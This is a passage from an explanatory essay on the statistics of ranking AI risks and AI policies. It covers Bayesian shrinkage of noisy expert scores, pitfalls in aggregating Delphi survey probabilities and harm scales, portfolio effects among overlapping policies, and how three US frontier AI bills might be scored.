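In the simulation, the weight on the estimate, w, is 100² ÷ (100² + 50²) = 0.8 for the grounded charities and 100² ÷ (100² + 200²) = 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded charity and 50 for a speculative one. After this correction, titotal's donor chose correctly about 75% of the time.

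The same correction changes the order of the top areas in the research survey. The 76 scores average 13.7, which can serve as the prior, and their standard deviation is 3.6. Some of that spread is noise, so suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that individual answers in every area have a variance of 0.5, about the same as for the monitoring of AI agents.

| Research area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Published score | w | Adjusted score |
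|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 3, 4 | 21.25 | 0.59 | 18.2 |
| Tests for help with weapons | 3, 3 | 20.22 | 0.57 | 17.4 |
| Tests for deception and scheming | 4, 4 | 20.19 | 0.64 | 17.8 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 | 0.80 | 18.5 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4, 4 | 19.13 | 0.65 | 17.2 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 | 0.89 | 18.0 |

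Monitoring of AI agents moves from fourth place to first, and the weapons tests fall from second to fifth. The adjusted scores of all six areas are within 1.3 points of each other. A different assumption about the true spread would change these scores, but those of the areas with three or four raters would still fall the most.

For scores that span several orders of magnitude, it makes more sense to adjust the logarithms. Suppose a problem's score is 100 times the typical one. If the errors vary as much as the true values, w is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 10 times the typical one. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, w is 0.2 and the adjusted score is about 2.5 times the typical one.

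Evidence that shrinkage works outside simulations comes mainly from settings with many measured results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd (2026) tested a version at Meta and found that it gave less bias than existing methods and more reliable intervals, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A large company can learn the spread of true effects from its past experiments, but people who rank AI priorities have to guess it.

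That guess can decide the ranking. The penalty for a speculative cause depends on how large its errors are relative to the spread of true values, so if a field's errors and its spread are both twice as large, it deserves no extra penalty. Someone who gave research on AI catastrophes the same prior as malaria nets would push almost any estimate for it down to the prior. titotal lists other obstacles, including errors shared by similar projects, which make the curse smaller, and the shape of the distributions, which matters because the curse concerns extreme cases.

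The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't apply a general correction, partly because of these difficulties. It believes that examining leading charities closely already reduces the problem, and it makes some specific adjustments. For example, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on income by 0.13, because the estimate rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. titotal agrees that adding a full correction to the deworming adjustment would count some of the same error twice, but suspects that GiveWell still favours the less certain of two charities after examining both equally closely. Close examination seems better than a general correction where it is possible, but it is hard to see what there would be to examine in a research area with three ratings and no results.

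### How raters use words and small probabilities

Shrinkage removes noise that differs from item to item, but not differences in how people understand the question. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives those words fixed meanings. Many readers took "very likely" (at least 90%) to mean much less, and "very unlikely" (at most 10%) to mean much more. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

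Differences in how raters interpret probability words change a product most when the probabilities are low. If one rater reads "likely" as 60% and another reads it as 90%, their expected losses differ by a factor of 1.5, but if they read "unlikely" as 5% and 30%, the losses differ by a factor of 6. Scores for rare and severe risks are therefore the least reliable, because they depend on words like "unlikely".

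Asking for percentages removes this ambiguity but not disagreement between groups. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters. The same pattern appeared when superforecasters estimated Carlsmith's premises. Experts know more about the technology, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks. Superforecasters earned their track records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

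If the same people rate every item, a tendency to give high probabilities may not affect the ranking. It can change the ranking if specialists rate the catastrophic risks and generalists rate the everyday ones, or if the tendency affects only extreme outcomes. An eightfold difference like the one in the tournament would move a catastrophic risk past many ordinary ones.

According to Saeri and colleagues, the Delphi panel gave 18 of its 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the figure, though not below the 21.5% that the panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. If 85% is implausibly high, either the risks overlap heavily or many of the probabilities are too high.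 Asking the panel for the overall chance of catastrophe would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise expert belief and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They also warn that small changes to the definition of "catastrophic" could move individual risks across the 10% line. Their 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for a mistake that most such experts share.

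### Reporting a score

The number of digits should follow from the size of the error. For the research survey, with errors of one to three points, the data support no more than "about 20" for second and third place. For a product of three factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 10, even one digit is too many. If the best guess is €1 million, "probably between €20,000 and €50 million" is a more accurate description than "€1.04 million". It still helps to keep every digit until the end of the calculation, since early rounding creates additional ties and reversals.

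A range of ranks shows how secure an item's place is better than an interval for its score does, because the other scores are uncertain too. To find this range, a computer redraws each item's raters at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, then recalculates the whole ranking and records each item's place. After a few thousand rounds, the results might show that an area ranked between 2nd and 19th in 90% of them. The method fails when there are very few raters. All three raters gave the survey's top area a 5 for importance, so every redraw gives 5 again and its importance looks certain. Using the typical variance from other areas, as in the table above, avoids this.

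Tiers suit readers who only need to know roughly where an item stands. If a typical score has a standard error of 2 points, two scores must differ by about 5.5 points to be significantly different at the 95% level. The survey's scores span less than 17 points, so there is room for about three tiers. But tier boundaries arbitrarily separate items with similar scores, as cell edges do in a risk matrix. Reporting each area's probability of being in the top ten avoids this, and it suits a funder who can fund ten areas.

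Some uncertainty is cheap to reduce. Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters, so an area with three ratings needs nine more. O'Brien and colleagues contacted 45 additional experts in February 2025 for the categories with the fewest answers. A funder deciding whether to spend $10 million on an area with three raters could first pay a dozen specialists for an hour each. This would be a waste for an area that would stay in the bottom tier whatever they answered.

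## Combining raters, kinds of harm and categories

In a survey, each rater scores each item on each factor. Analysts then reduce these numbers to one score per item through several rounds of averaging, multiplying and adding. The order of these steps can change the ranking, even if the raters' answers stay the same.

### Multiplying before or after averaging

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each research area's average ratings. They could instead have multiplied each expert's two ratings and averaged the products. The table compares the two methods for three imaginary areas.

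| Area | Rater 1 (importance, tractability) | Rater 2 (importance, tractability) | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 9 | 5 |

In area A, one expert sees an excellent opportunity and the other sees none. In area C, neither expert thinks the area does well on both questions. Multiplying the averages gives all three areas the same score, which is odd if the team wanted areas that do well on both. The difference between the last two columns is the covariance of the two ratings across experts.

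Averaging the products makes more sense if each expert has a consistent picture of the area and the funder doesn't know whose picture is right. But some people agree with almost any statement, and their pairs of high ratings would raise the average. The method also needs both ratings from every expert. The survey's top area has three ratings for importance and four for tractability, so at least one tractability rating would be dropped.

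The choice matters most where experts disagree, as they did about verifiable and robust AI architectures. That area's published score is 13.06, but given its variances, the average of the products could be anywhere from about 10 to 16.

### Averaging probabilities

Researchers can combine a panel's probabilities by taking their ordinary (arithmetic) mean or by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For two experts, the geometric method multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability.

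Suppose two experts give one risk 1% and 30%, and both give another risk 10%. The arithmetic means are 15.5% and 10%, so the disputed risk ranks first. The geometric mean of the odds gives 6.2% and 10%, which reverses the ranking. An expected loss needs the arithmetic mean, as with the chains of probabilities about AI. The geometric method also gives 0% for the whole panel if a single expert answers 0%.

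The two methods also differ when a researcher merges levels of severity. One expert gives a risk an 80% chance of mild harm, 2% of severe harm and 18% of catastrophe, and another gives 20%, 78% and 2%. With arithmetic means, the chance of severe harm or worse is 50%, whether the researcher merges the two upper levels before or after averaging. With geometric means, it is 50% if they merge first and 32% if they average first.

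MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the Delphi study, publishes the arithmetic average of the experts' allocations, so readers can safely add its figures for neighbouring levels. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities on MIT's public results website is the average probability that experts gave to the "catastrophic" level, although the site describes its default bars as the percentage of experts who chose that level. Experts could produce that average by all answering about 21.5%, or by a fifth of them being certain of catastrophe and the rest giving it almost no chance. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level.

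Either kind of averaging can give the wrong answer if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose an event normally has a 1% chance, and two experts each find a different, independent clue that raises it to 10%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 11, so together they raise the chance to 55%, but the average of the experts' answers is still 10%. This probably matters little for the Delphi panel, because the experts saw one another's reasons between rounds and many had presumably read the same research.

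### Different experts for each item

Each risk in the Delphi study had its own group of raters, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and the groups may also differ in outlook.

Suppose pessimistic experts give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe and optimistic experts give every risk 5%. A risk rated by three pessimists and one optimist then averages 16.25%, while a risk rated by one pessimist and three optimists averages 8.75%, even though every expert considers the two equally likely to end in catastrophe.

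Analysts can correct for this by using risks that several experts rated to estimate how high or low each expert's answers tend to be. The Delphi data might allow this correction, since experts typically rated several risks, but the published figures are plain averages. Environmental harm had the fewest raters and is one of only five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. Readers can't tell from its average whether the risk is unusually serious or its raters are unusually pessimistic.

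For one question, the whole panel saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th on this question but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have seemed more striking, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale doesn't capture. The difference between the groups of raters could also explain part of the gap.

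### Ten areas of harm on one scale

For each risk, the experts had to rate very different harms on a single five-level scale. The researchers defined each level for ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The table shows three of these areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
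|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

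Placing different harms on the same level implies an exchange rate between them, and here the rate changes from level to level. At the top of "substantial", 99 casualties match $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of "severe", a million deaths match $10 billion, or $10,000 each. At the bottom of "catastrophic", a million deaths match $100 billion, or $100,000 each. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. A risk that mainly costs money can therefore count as catastrophic with a hundredth of the harm that a deadly risk would need.

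Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, a 10% chance of lock-in would be a hundred times worse than a 10% chance of the smallest physical catastrophe, but both add the same amount to the score.

One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale doesn't specify. If two experts are both certain of a $50 billion loss, one might put all 100 points on "severe" and the other all 100 on "catastrophic". Averaging their answers would then give a 50% chance of catastrophe, although neither expects a loss of $100 billion.

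The experts also counted money in different ways. One, commenting on fraud, set the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year ($100 billion spread over the question's five years) and argued that AI scams already exceeded it. A rater who took "catastrophic" to mean a single $100 billion event would give fraud a far lower chance. The panellist who asked about the gap also noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be catastrophic on this scale, even if society came out ahead. The scale doesn't specify whether raters should subtract gains from losses.

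### Worst area, sum or weighted average

Many risks cause several kinds of harm at once, and MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied. This makes the catastrophic level easier to reach than it would be under any single column of the scale. If a risk had an independent 2% chance of catastrophe in each of the ten areas, its chance of catastrophe in at least one would be 18%. The experts' probabilities are therefore hard to compare with those from forecasting tournaments, which gave between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. One of those tournaments required 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe.

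The obvious alternative is to add up the levels for all ten areas. The table compares the two rules for three imaginary risks.

| Risk | Highest level | Sum of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Severe in one area, negligible in the other nine | 4 | 13 |
| Severe in all ten areas | 4 | 40 |
| Minor in all ten areas | 2 | 20 |

The sum ranks ten minor harms above one severe harm, although the severe harm could be hundreds of thousands of deaths. The highest-level rule avoids this but can't tell a risk that is severe in one area from a risk that is severe in all ten. If the levels were properly matched across areas, this would usually cause an error of less than one level, because most of the levels for financial loss cover a hundredfold range and ten equal harms add up to only ten times one of them. The rule's main weakness is that the levels aren't matched, so the same level can mean different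 amounts of harm in different areas.

People who build composite indicators, which combine many measures into one index to rank countries, have studied this problem for decades. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* tests whether such indices are meaningful, which requires that the ranking not depend on the units of the measures. Ebert and Welsch's *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004) works out which averages pass this test. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarises their result. Arithmetic averages are meaningful only if all the measures share a comparable scale. Measures on ratio scales with unrelated units, such as deaths and dollars, must again be multiplied, here in a geometric average, and every value must be above zero.

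The choice of average can change a ranking a great deal. When the handbook ranks 23 countries on technology with equal weights, South Korea comes 5th with an arithmetic average and 16th with a geometric one. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that power means, a wider family of averages, still let a good result on one measure make up for a bad one on another, so a ranking needs to be checked for how much it depends on the method.

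A meaningful average can still be the wrong one for harms. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) counts the geometric average's penalty for uneven results as an advantage. The OECD handbook illustrates the penalty with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scoring 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic average of 6, but their geometric averages are 2.14 and 6. This suits an index of achievements, in which an uneven country ought to rank lower. If the numbers measure harm, however, the geometric average makes a disaster concentrated in one area look about a third as bad as a moderate harm spread over four. A risk that killed a million people but caused no financial loss would score zero, because a single zero makes the whole average zero.

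The remaining option is to convert the harms to one unit and add them, which requires weights. The handbook stresses that weights in a sum are trade-offs, not measures of importance. Suppose someone divides each kind of harm by its largest value on the list and gives deaths and money equal weight. If the deadliest risk kills a million people and the costliest loses $100 billion, a death counts as much as $100,000. Adding a risk that could cost $10 trillion raises this to $10 million, even though nobody's view of the value of a life has changed. Stating the exchange rate directly is safer.

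Overlapping areas of harm also distort a sum. A fire that destroys a data centre is property damage, financial loss and perhaps infrastructure damage, so a sum with equal weights could count the same loss three times. The handbook advises checking for overlap by looking at what the measures mean as well as how strongly they correlate.

Experts on AI may know best how likely each harm is, but they have no special authority on how large a financial loss would be as bad as losing a free election. The handbook lets ordinary voters set the top-level weights in an index that combines economic, social and environmental measures. That seems right for AI harms too, though voters would need to see the exchange rates between harms in plain terms.

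### Splitting and merging categories

Suppose a list ranks AI risks by expected annual loss, with AI-enabled fraud first at €12 billion and faulty AI-written software second at €6 billion. If the editor splits fraud into cloned voices (€5 billion), fake shops (€4 billion) and phishing (€3 billion), faulty software moves to first place. Narrow risks score lower in such a list because each contains only part of the loss, whereas under ITN narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones.

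The top concerns in the Delphi study show how much the choice of categories can matter. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, where AI-generated misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the facts, got 21.6%. A single category combining those two would have got between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both. The combined category would have come first if more than about a fifth of those who chose loss of consensus reality hadn't also chosen disinformation. But dangerous capabilities also got 21.6%, and combining it with weapons and cyberattacks would have given that category at least 26.8%.

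Those two categories overlap, which would be a good reason to merge them. Saeri and colleagues put harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come from misalignment or accident. They accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The panel gave the two risks a 21.0% and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and some of that probability must cover the same events. Saeri and colleagues chose their 24 categories partly because the taxonomy aimed to keep them separate, and partly because finer ones would have meant more work for the experts.

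MIT's website can also merge risks into broad domains by averaging the risks in each, which is the wrong calculation for probabilities. If a domain contains one risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe and another with 4%, the average is 12%, but the chance of a catastrophe from either is at least 20%. Adding a nearly harmless risk to the domain would lower the average without making the domain any safer.

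When raters rank items and the points for each place are added up, removing one item can even reverse the order of the others. In an example from the OECD handbook, seven rankings give options A, B, C and D totals of 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. Removing D, the lowest scorer, while keeping the other three in the same order in every ranking changes the totals to 6 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C, so A falls from first to last.

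### Causes listed beside harms

The Delphi study ranks competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, among the five most severe risks, and governance failure is also on its list. Both cause harm indirectly, by making accidents, weapons and unsafe products more likely, and these are listed separately. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, including racing and unsafe deployment. Experts also cited suicides linked to chatbots as evidence under both competitive dynamics and loss of human agency.

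The handbook criticises a similar mistake in indices of innovation, which often add research spending (an input) to the number of new products (an output). A table with causes in the rows and harms in the columns keeps them separate. The table below uses made-up probabilities and assumes that at most one of the catastrophes happens.

| Cause | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
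| Rushed release of a model | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Any other cause | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Total | 5% | 5% | 10% |

A single list would show rushed releases at 6%, cyberattacks at 5% and biological weapons at 5%. These add up to 16%, but the chance of a catastrophe is only 10%, because the list counts every catastrophe from a rushed release twice. The list also ranks rushed releases above cyberattacks and biological weapons, although they are a cause of both rather than a separate risk.

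### From single risks to a total

The 85% chance of at least one catastrophe is based on the assumption that the 18 risks with a chance of 10% or more are independent. Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating such a total from their figures, because they didn't ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The table shows how much correlation changes this total if each of the 18 risks has a chance of exactly 10%.

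| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| All happen or none does | 10% | 1.8 |
| They share a cause | 33% | 1.8 |
| They are independent | 85% | 1.8 |

In the middle row, there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very dangerous, in which case each risk has a 46% chance of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise each has a 1% chance. The average for each risk is still 10%, but in the dangerous case about eight catastrophes happen within five years. A government that plans for them one at a time would be unprepared for that many.

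The last column is the same in every row because averages add up whether or not the risks are correlated. The expected losses of separate risks can therefore be added even if the risks tend to happen together, provided that they don't harm the same people twice. Adding entries that describe one event under several names would count that event more than once. If all 18 entries were names for the same catastrophe, the average number of catastrophes would be 0.1.

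Even for independent risks, the total chance of catastrophe depends on whether the researcher combines the experts or the risks first. Suppose one expert gives each of the 18 risks a 20% chance and another gives each of them 0%. Averaging the experts first gives 10% for every risk and an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Combining the risks first gives 98% for the first expert and 0% for the second, which average 49%. The 85% is too high because it assumes the risks are still independent after averaging, when one catastrophe would show that the second expert was wrong about all of them.

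## From a ranked list of risks to a choice of policies

Suppose everyone agreed on how to rank the risks of AI. A government would still have to choose among policies, and the largest risk need not be the best place to act, as with the hospital that gained most from fixing its billing errors. The value of a policy depends on how much risk it removes, whether anyone adopts and enforces it, and what it costs:

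value = chance of adoption × (chance of enforcement × risk removed − costs and side effects)

The chance of enforcement is the probability that the authorities enforce the policy if it is adopted, and the risk removed is the fall in expected loss if they do. Costs are not multiplied by the chance of enforcement because honest companies pay to comply even if nobody checks on the others.

Suppose AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers cost a country €500 million a year, and fake invoices written by AI cost it €50 million. A security standard for hospitals would prevent 4% of the hospital losses, or €20 million a year. It has a 30% chance of adoption and, if adopted, an 80% chance of enforcement, and it would cost €10 million a year. Its expected value is 0.3 × (0.8 × 20 − 10), or €1.8 million a year. A rule that banks must check the payee's name against the account would prevent 60% of the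 invoice losses, or €30 million a year. It has a 70% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 90% chance of enforcement, and it would cost €5 million a year. Its expected value is 0.7 × (0.9 × 30 − 5), or €15.4 million a year, more than eight times that of the hospital standard, although invoice fraud causes only a tenth of the losses.

A score that only multiplies can't subtract a policy's cost. If the hospital standard cost €20 million a year, multiplying the two chances by the risk removed would still give €4.8 million, but the true value would be −€1.2 million.

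### What experts expected mitigation to achieve

The Delphi panel rated how dangerous the risks were, not the value of acting on them, but its second scenario, with pragmatic mitigations, gives some idea of how much risk organisations and governments could remove. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe within five years for five risks, using figures from Saeri and colleagues.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the start |
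|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 | 58% |

Competitive dynamics has the lowest starting risk of the five and ties for the largest fall. Power centralisation starts third and falls least.

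Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't support reading the falls as a measure of tractability. They give three possible reasons why the riskiest items fell furthest. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had more room to fall, which they call headroom. If mitigations halved every risk, a 20% risk would fall by 10 points and a 10% risk by 5, although both are equally tractable in proportional terms.

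Dividing each risk's fall by its starting level removes that effect, and competitive dynamics still comes first. But the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. If experts were reluctant to go lower, a risk that started at 10% could fall by half at most, while one that started at 20% could fall by three quarters. Competitive dynamics lost about 83% of its excess over 5%, and none of the other four lost more than about two thirds. So room to fall alone probably doesn't explain its large drop.

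The scenario also assumes that the measures are adopted, which matters most for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer who slows down for safety bears the cost while society gets most of the benefit. The panel may therefore have expected the largest relative improvement from the measures that developers and states are least likely to adopt.

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while inequality and power centralisation were each at 11%. One expert called power centralisation stubborn because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate may need another kind of response, such as restricting deployment, a moratorium on development or helping society adapt. They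 propose a separate Delphi study on how well particular mitigations work.

Such a study would have to score policies across the whole list of risks, because one policy can affect many risks. Saeri and colleagues note that measures applied to a model itself, such as filtering its inputs or protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, could reduce several kinds of harm. Suppose one measure cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points for each of five separate risks in the middle of the list, and another cuts the top risk by 6 percentage points. The first prevents more catastrophes on average (0.10 against 0.06), but a funder who starts with the top risk and looks for ways to reduce it may never consider the first measure.

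### When the top two policies do the same job

Scoring the policies instead of the risks still leaves a problem if the budget covers more than one policy. Suppose voice-cloning scams cost a country €60 million a year and fake online shops cost it €40 million a year. The government can afford two of three equally priced policies.

- Phone companies warn customers about synthetic voices, which stops 80% of the voice losses (€48 million).
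- Banks hold large transfers for a day, which stops 75% of the voice losses (€45 million).
- Police take down fake shops faster, which stops 50% of the shop losses (€20 million).

A government that works down the list will buy the warnings and the bank holds. But the warnings leave only €12 million of voice losses for the bank holds to prevent.

| Pair of policies | Sum of the separate scores | Losses actually prevented |
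|---|---|---|
| Warnings and bank holds | €93 million | €57 million |
| Warnings and shop takedowns | €68 million | €68 million |
| Bank holds and shop takedowns | €65 million | €65 million |

The two highest-scoring policies make the worst pair, assuming that the holds catch three quarters of the scams that get past the warnings. If both policies miss the same scams, the pair prevents only €48 million in losses.

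Rescoring after each choice solves this case. Once the government has paid for the warnings, the bank holds are worth €9 million and the takedowns €20 million. Rescoring fails when policies prevent much more together than separately. Suppose a safety standard for medical AI prevents only €2 million of losses by itself, because few firms follow it voluntarily, and a team of inspectors with no standard to enforce prevents nothing. Together they prevent €80 million. Each scores near the bottom of the list, so a government that picks policies one at a time will miss the pair. It has to compare whole packages. With 20 policies and a budget for five, there are 15,504 packages. A computer can easily compare them, but somebody has to judge how the policies interact, and there are 190 pairs.

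Managers often follow two rules. One is to choose the set of activities with the greatest total benefit, and the other is to rank the activities and fund them from the top until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that these rules conflict when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated.

Correlation can matter even when policies don't prevent the same losses. Suppose a health ministry wants protection against pathogens that criminals design with AI. Two of its three options rely on AI companies being able to recognise dangerous requests, a technique with a 60% chance of working. The third, screening orders for synthetic DNA, has an independent 50% chance of working. If the ministry funds the first two, there is a 60% chance that at least one works. If it funds one of them and the screening, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

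Whether this makes the second package better depends on what the ministry values. If each working defence prevents the same amount of separate harm, the top two are the right choice, because on average 1.2 defences will work instead of 1.1. If the ministry mainly fears having no defence at all, diversifying is better. Cox wrote the first rule in terms of expected utility, an average that weights each outcome by how much it matters to the decision maker, so the rule covers both cases, while a ranking covers only the first.

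Cox found this fault in scoring systems for homeland security, environmental hazards, software vulnerabilities and business risks. He recommended portfolio optimisation, which looks for the best set of items instead of the best individual items. Keisler and Linkov similarly object in *Managing a Portfolio of Risks* that traditional methods consider single sources of risk or just add them together. When projects are unrelated and have small effects, choosing from the top of the list down probably gives a set close to the best one. AI policies are more likely to overlap, since many of them aim to change what the same few companies do.

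### A shortlist of defences against AI-assisted bioweapons

In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research institute, collected proposals for stopping people from using AI to create a biological threat. They evaluated the proposals by projected feasibility and impact, and recommended seven strategies made up of twelve mitigations. These include filters on what biological design tools accept and produce, rewards for people who report safety flaws, enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment, and checks of metadata and logs before a company synthesises DNA.

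Dettman and colleagues reduced the overlap problem by arranging the proposals by the steps someone would take to create a threat with AI's help. Defences at different steps reinforce each other. If one stops half of all attempts at the design stage and another stops half of the remainder at the DNA order, a quarter get through. But if two defences at the same step stop the same half, half still get through. Sorting proposals by step is therefore an easy way to spot likely duplicates.

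They also counted five of the twelve mitigations as one strategy, all of which remove dangerous knowledge from models. A list that ranked all twelve separately could have given five places to variations on one idea. Their stated aim is a layered defence, and a shortlist of complementary measures suits that aim better than one top-ranked measure.

### Feasibility times impact

People who rate policies for feasibility and impact often multiply the two. If feasibility is the probability that a policy takes effect, and impact is the risk it would then remove, the product is the expected reduction in risk before costs. Ranking policies has the added difficulty that feasibility tends to fall as impact rises, because companies and their allies resist strict rules more than mild ones.

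Some American states have already passed laws that fit this pattern. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful AI models centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements are milder than making a company obtain a licence before it releases a model.

In a simple model of this pattern, a bill that would remove a share s of a risk has a 1 − s chance of passing, so its score, the expected reduction in risk, is s × (1 − s). A weak bill that would remove 20% of the risk has an 80% chance of passing, and a strong bill that would remove 80% has a 20% chance, so both score 0.16. A bill that would remove half the risk scores higher, at 0.25.

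The tied scores don't account for further attempts after a defeat. If supporters can try three times and each attempt is independent, the weak bill almost certainly passes, for an expected reduction of about 20%. The strong bill has a 49% chance of passing at least once, for an expected reduction of about 39%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because whoever blocked the bill once may well block it again, so the strong bill's advantage is smaller.

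Campaigners need to estimate how much their own work would change a bill's chance of passing, which a feasibility score doesn't measure. A high score can be a reason to work on something else, because it leaves less room for a campaign to raise the bill's chances. Suppose a mild bill would remove 2% of a risk, and a campaign could raise its chance of passing from 90% to 92%. A strict bill would remove 20%, and the same campaign could raise its chance from 10% to 13%. Multiplying feasibility by impact gives 1.8% for the mild bill and 2% for the strict one, nearly a tie. But campaigning for the mild bill would remove an expected 0.04% of the risk, while campaigning for the strict one would remove 0.6%, fifteen times as much.

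### Three bills in the US Congress

Three proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, show how hard it is to rate feasibility and impact. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations. They would also leave stronger state laws in force and let the government block dangerous models.

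Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

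None of the three is law. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The table uses invented numbers, which are not forecasts, to show how the scoring could go.

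| Bill | Chance of taking effect (invented) | Risk removed if it does (invented) | Expected reduction | Feasibility × impact, rated 1 to 5 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| MONITOR Act | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| SAFE AI Act | 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The MONITOR Act ranks first by ratings because it is average on both factors, and the weakest and strongest bills get the same score. The SAFE AI Act ranks first by percentages, but if its chance were 3% instead of 5%, its expected reduction would be 0.75% and it would come last. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance in politics, so although percentages are the better method, they don't settle the order either.

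The real bills also do not fit the rule that stronger policies have less support. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, although Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. A rater who assumed that the strictest bill must be the most partisan would therefore be wrong. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs quotes Maloy in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as supporting clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

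Impact is no easier to rate, because it has to be the difference between what happens with the law and what would happen without it. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, its immediate effect would be small, and most of its value would come from making the approach harder for a later administration to drop. State transparency laws likewise reduce what a federal transparency rule would add.

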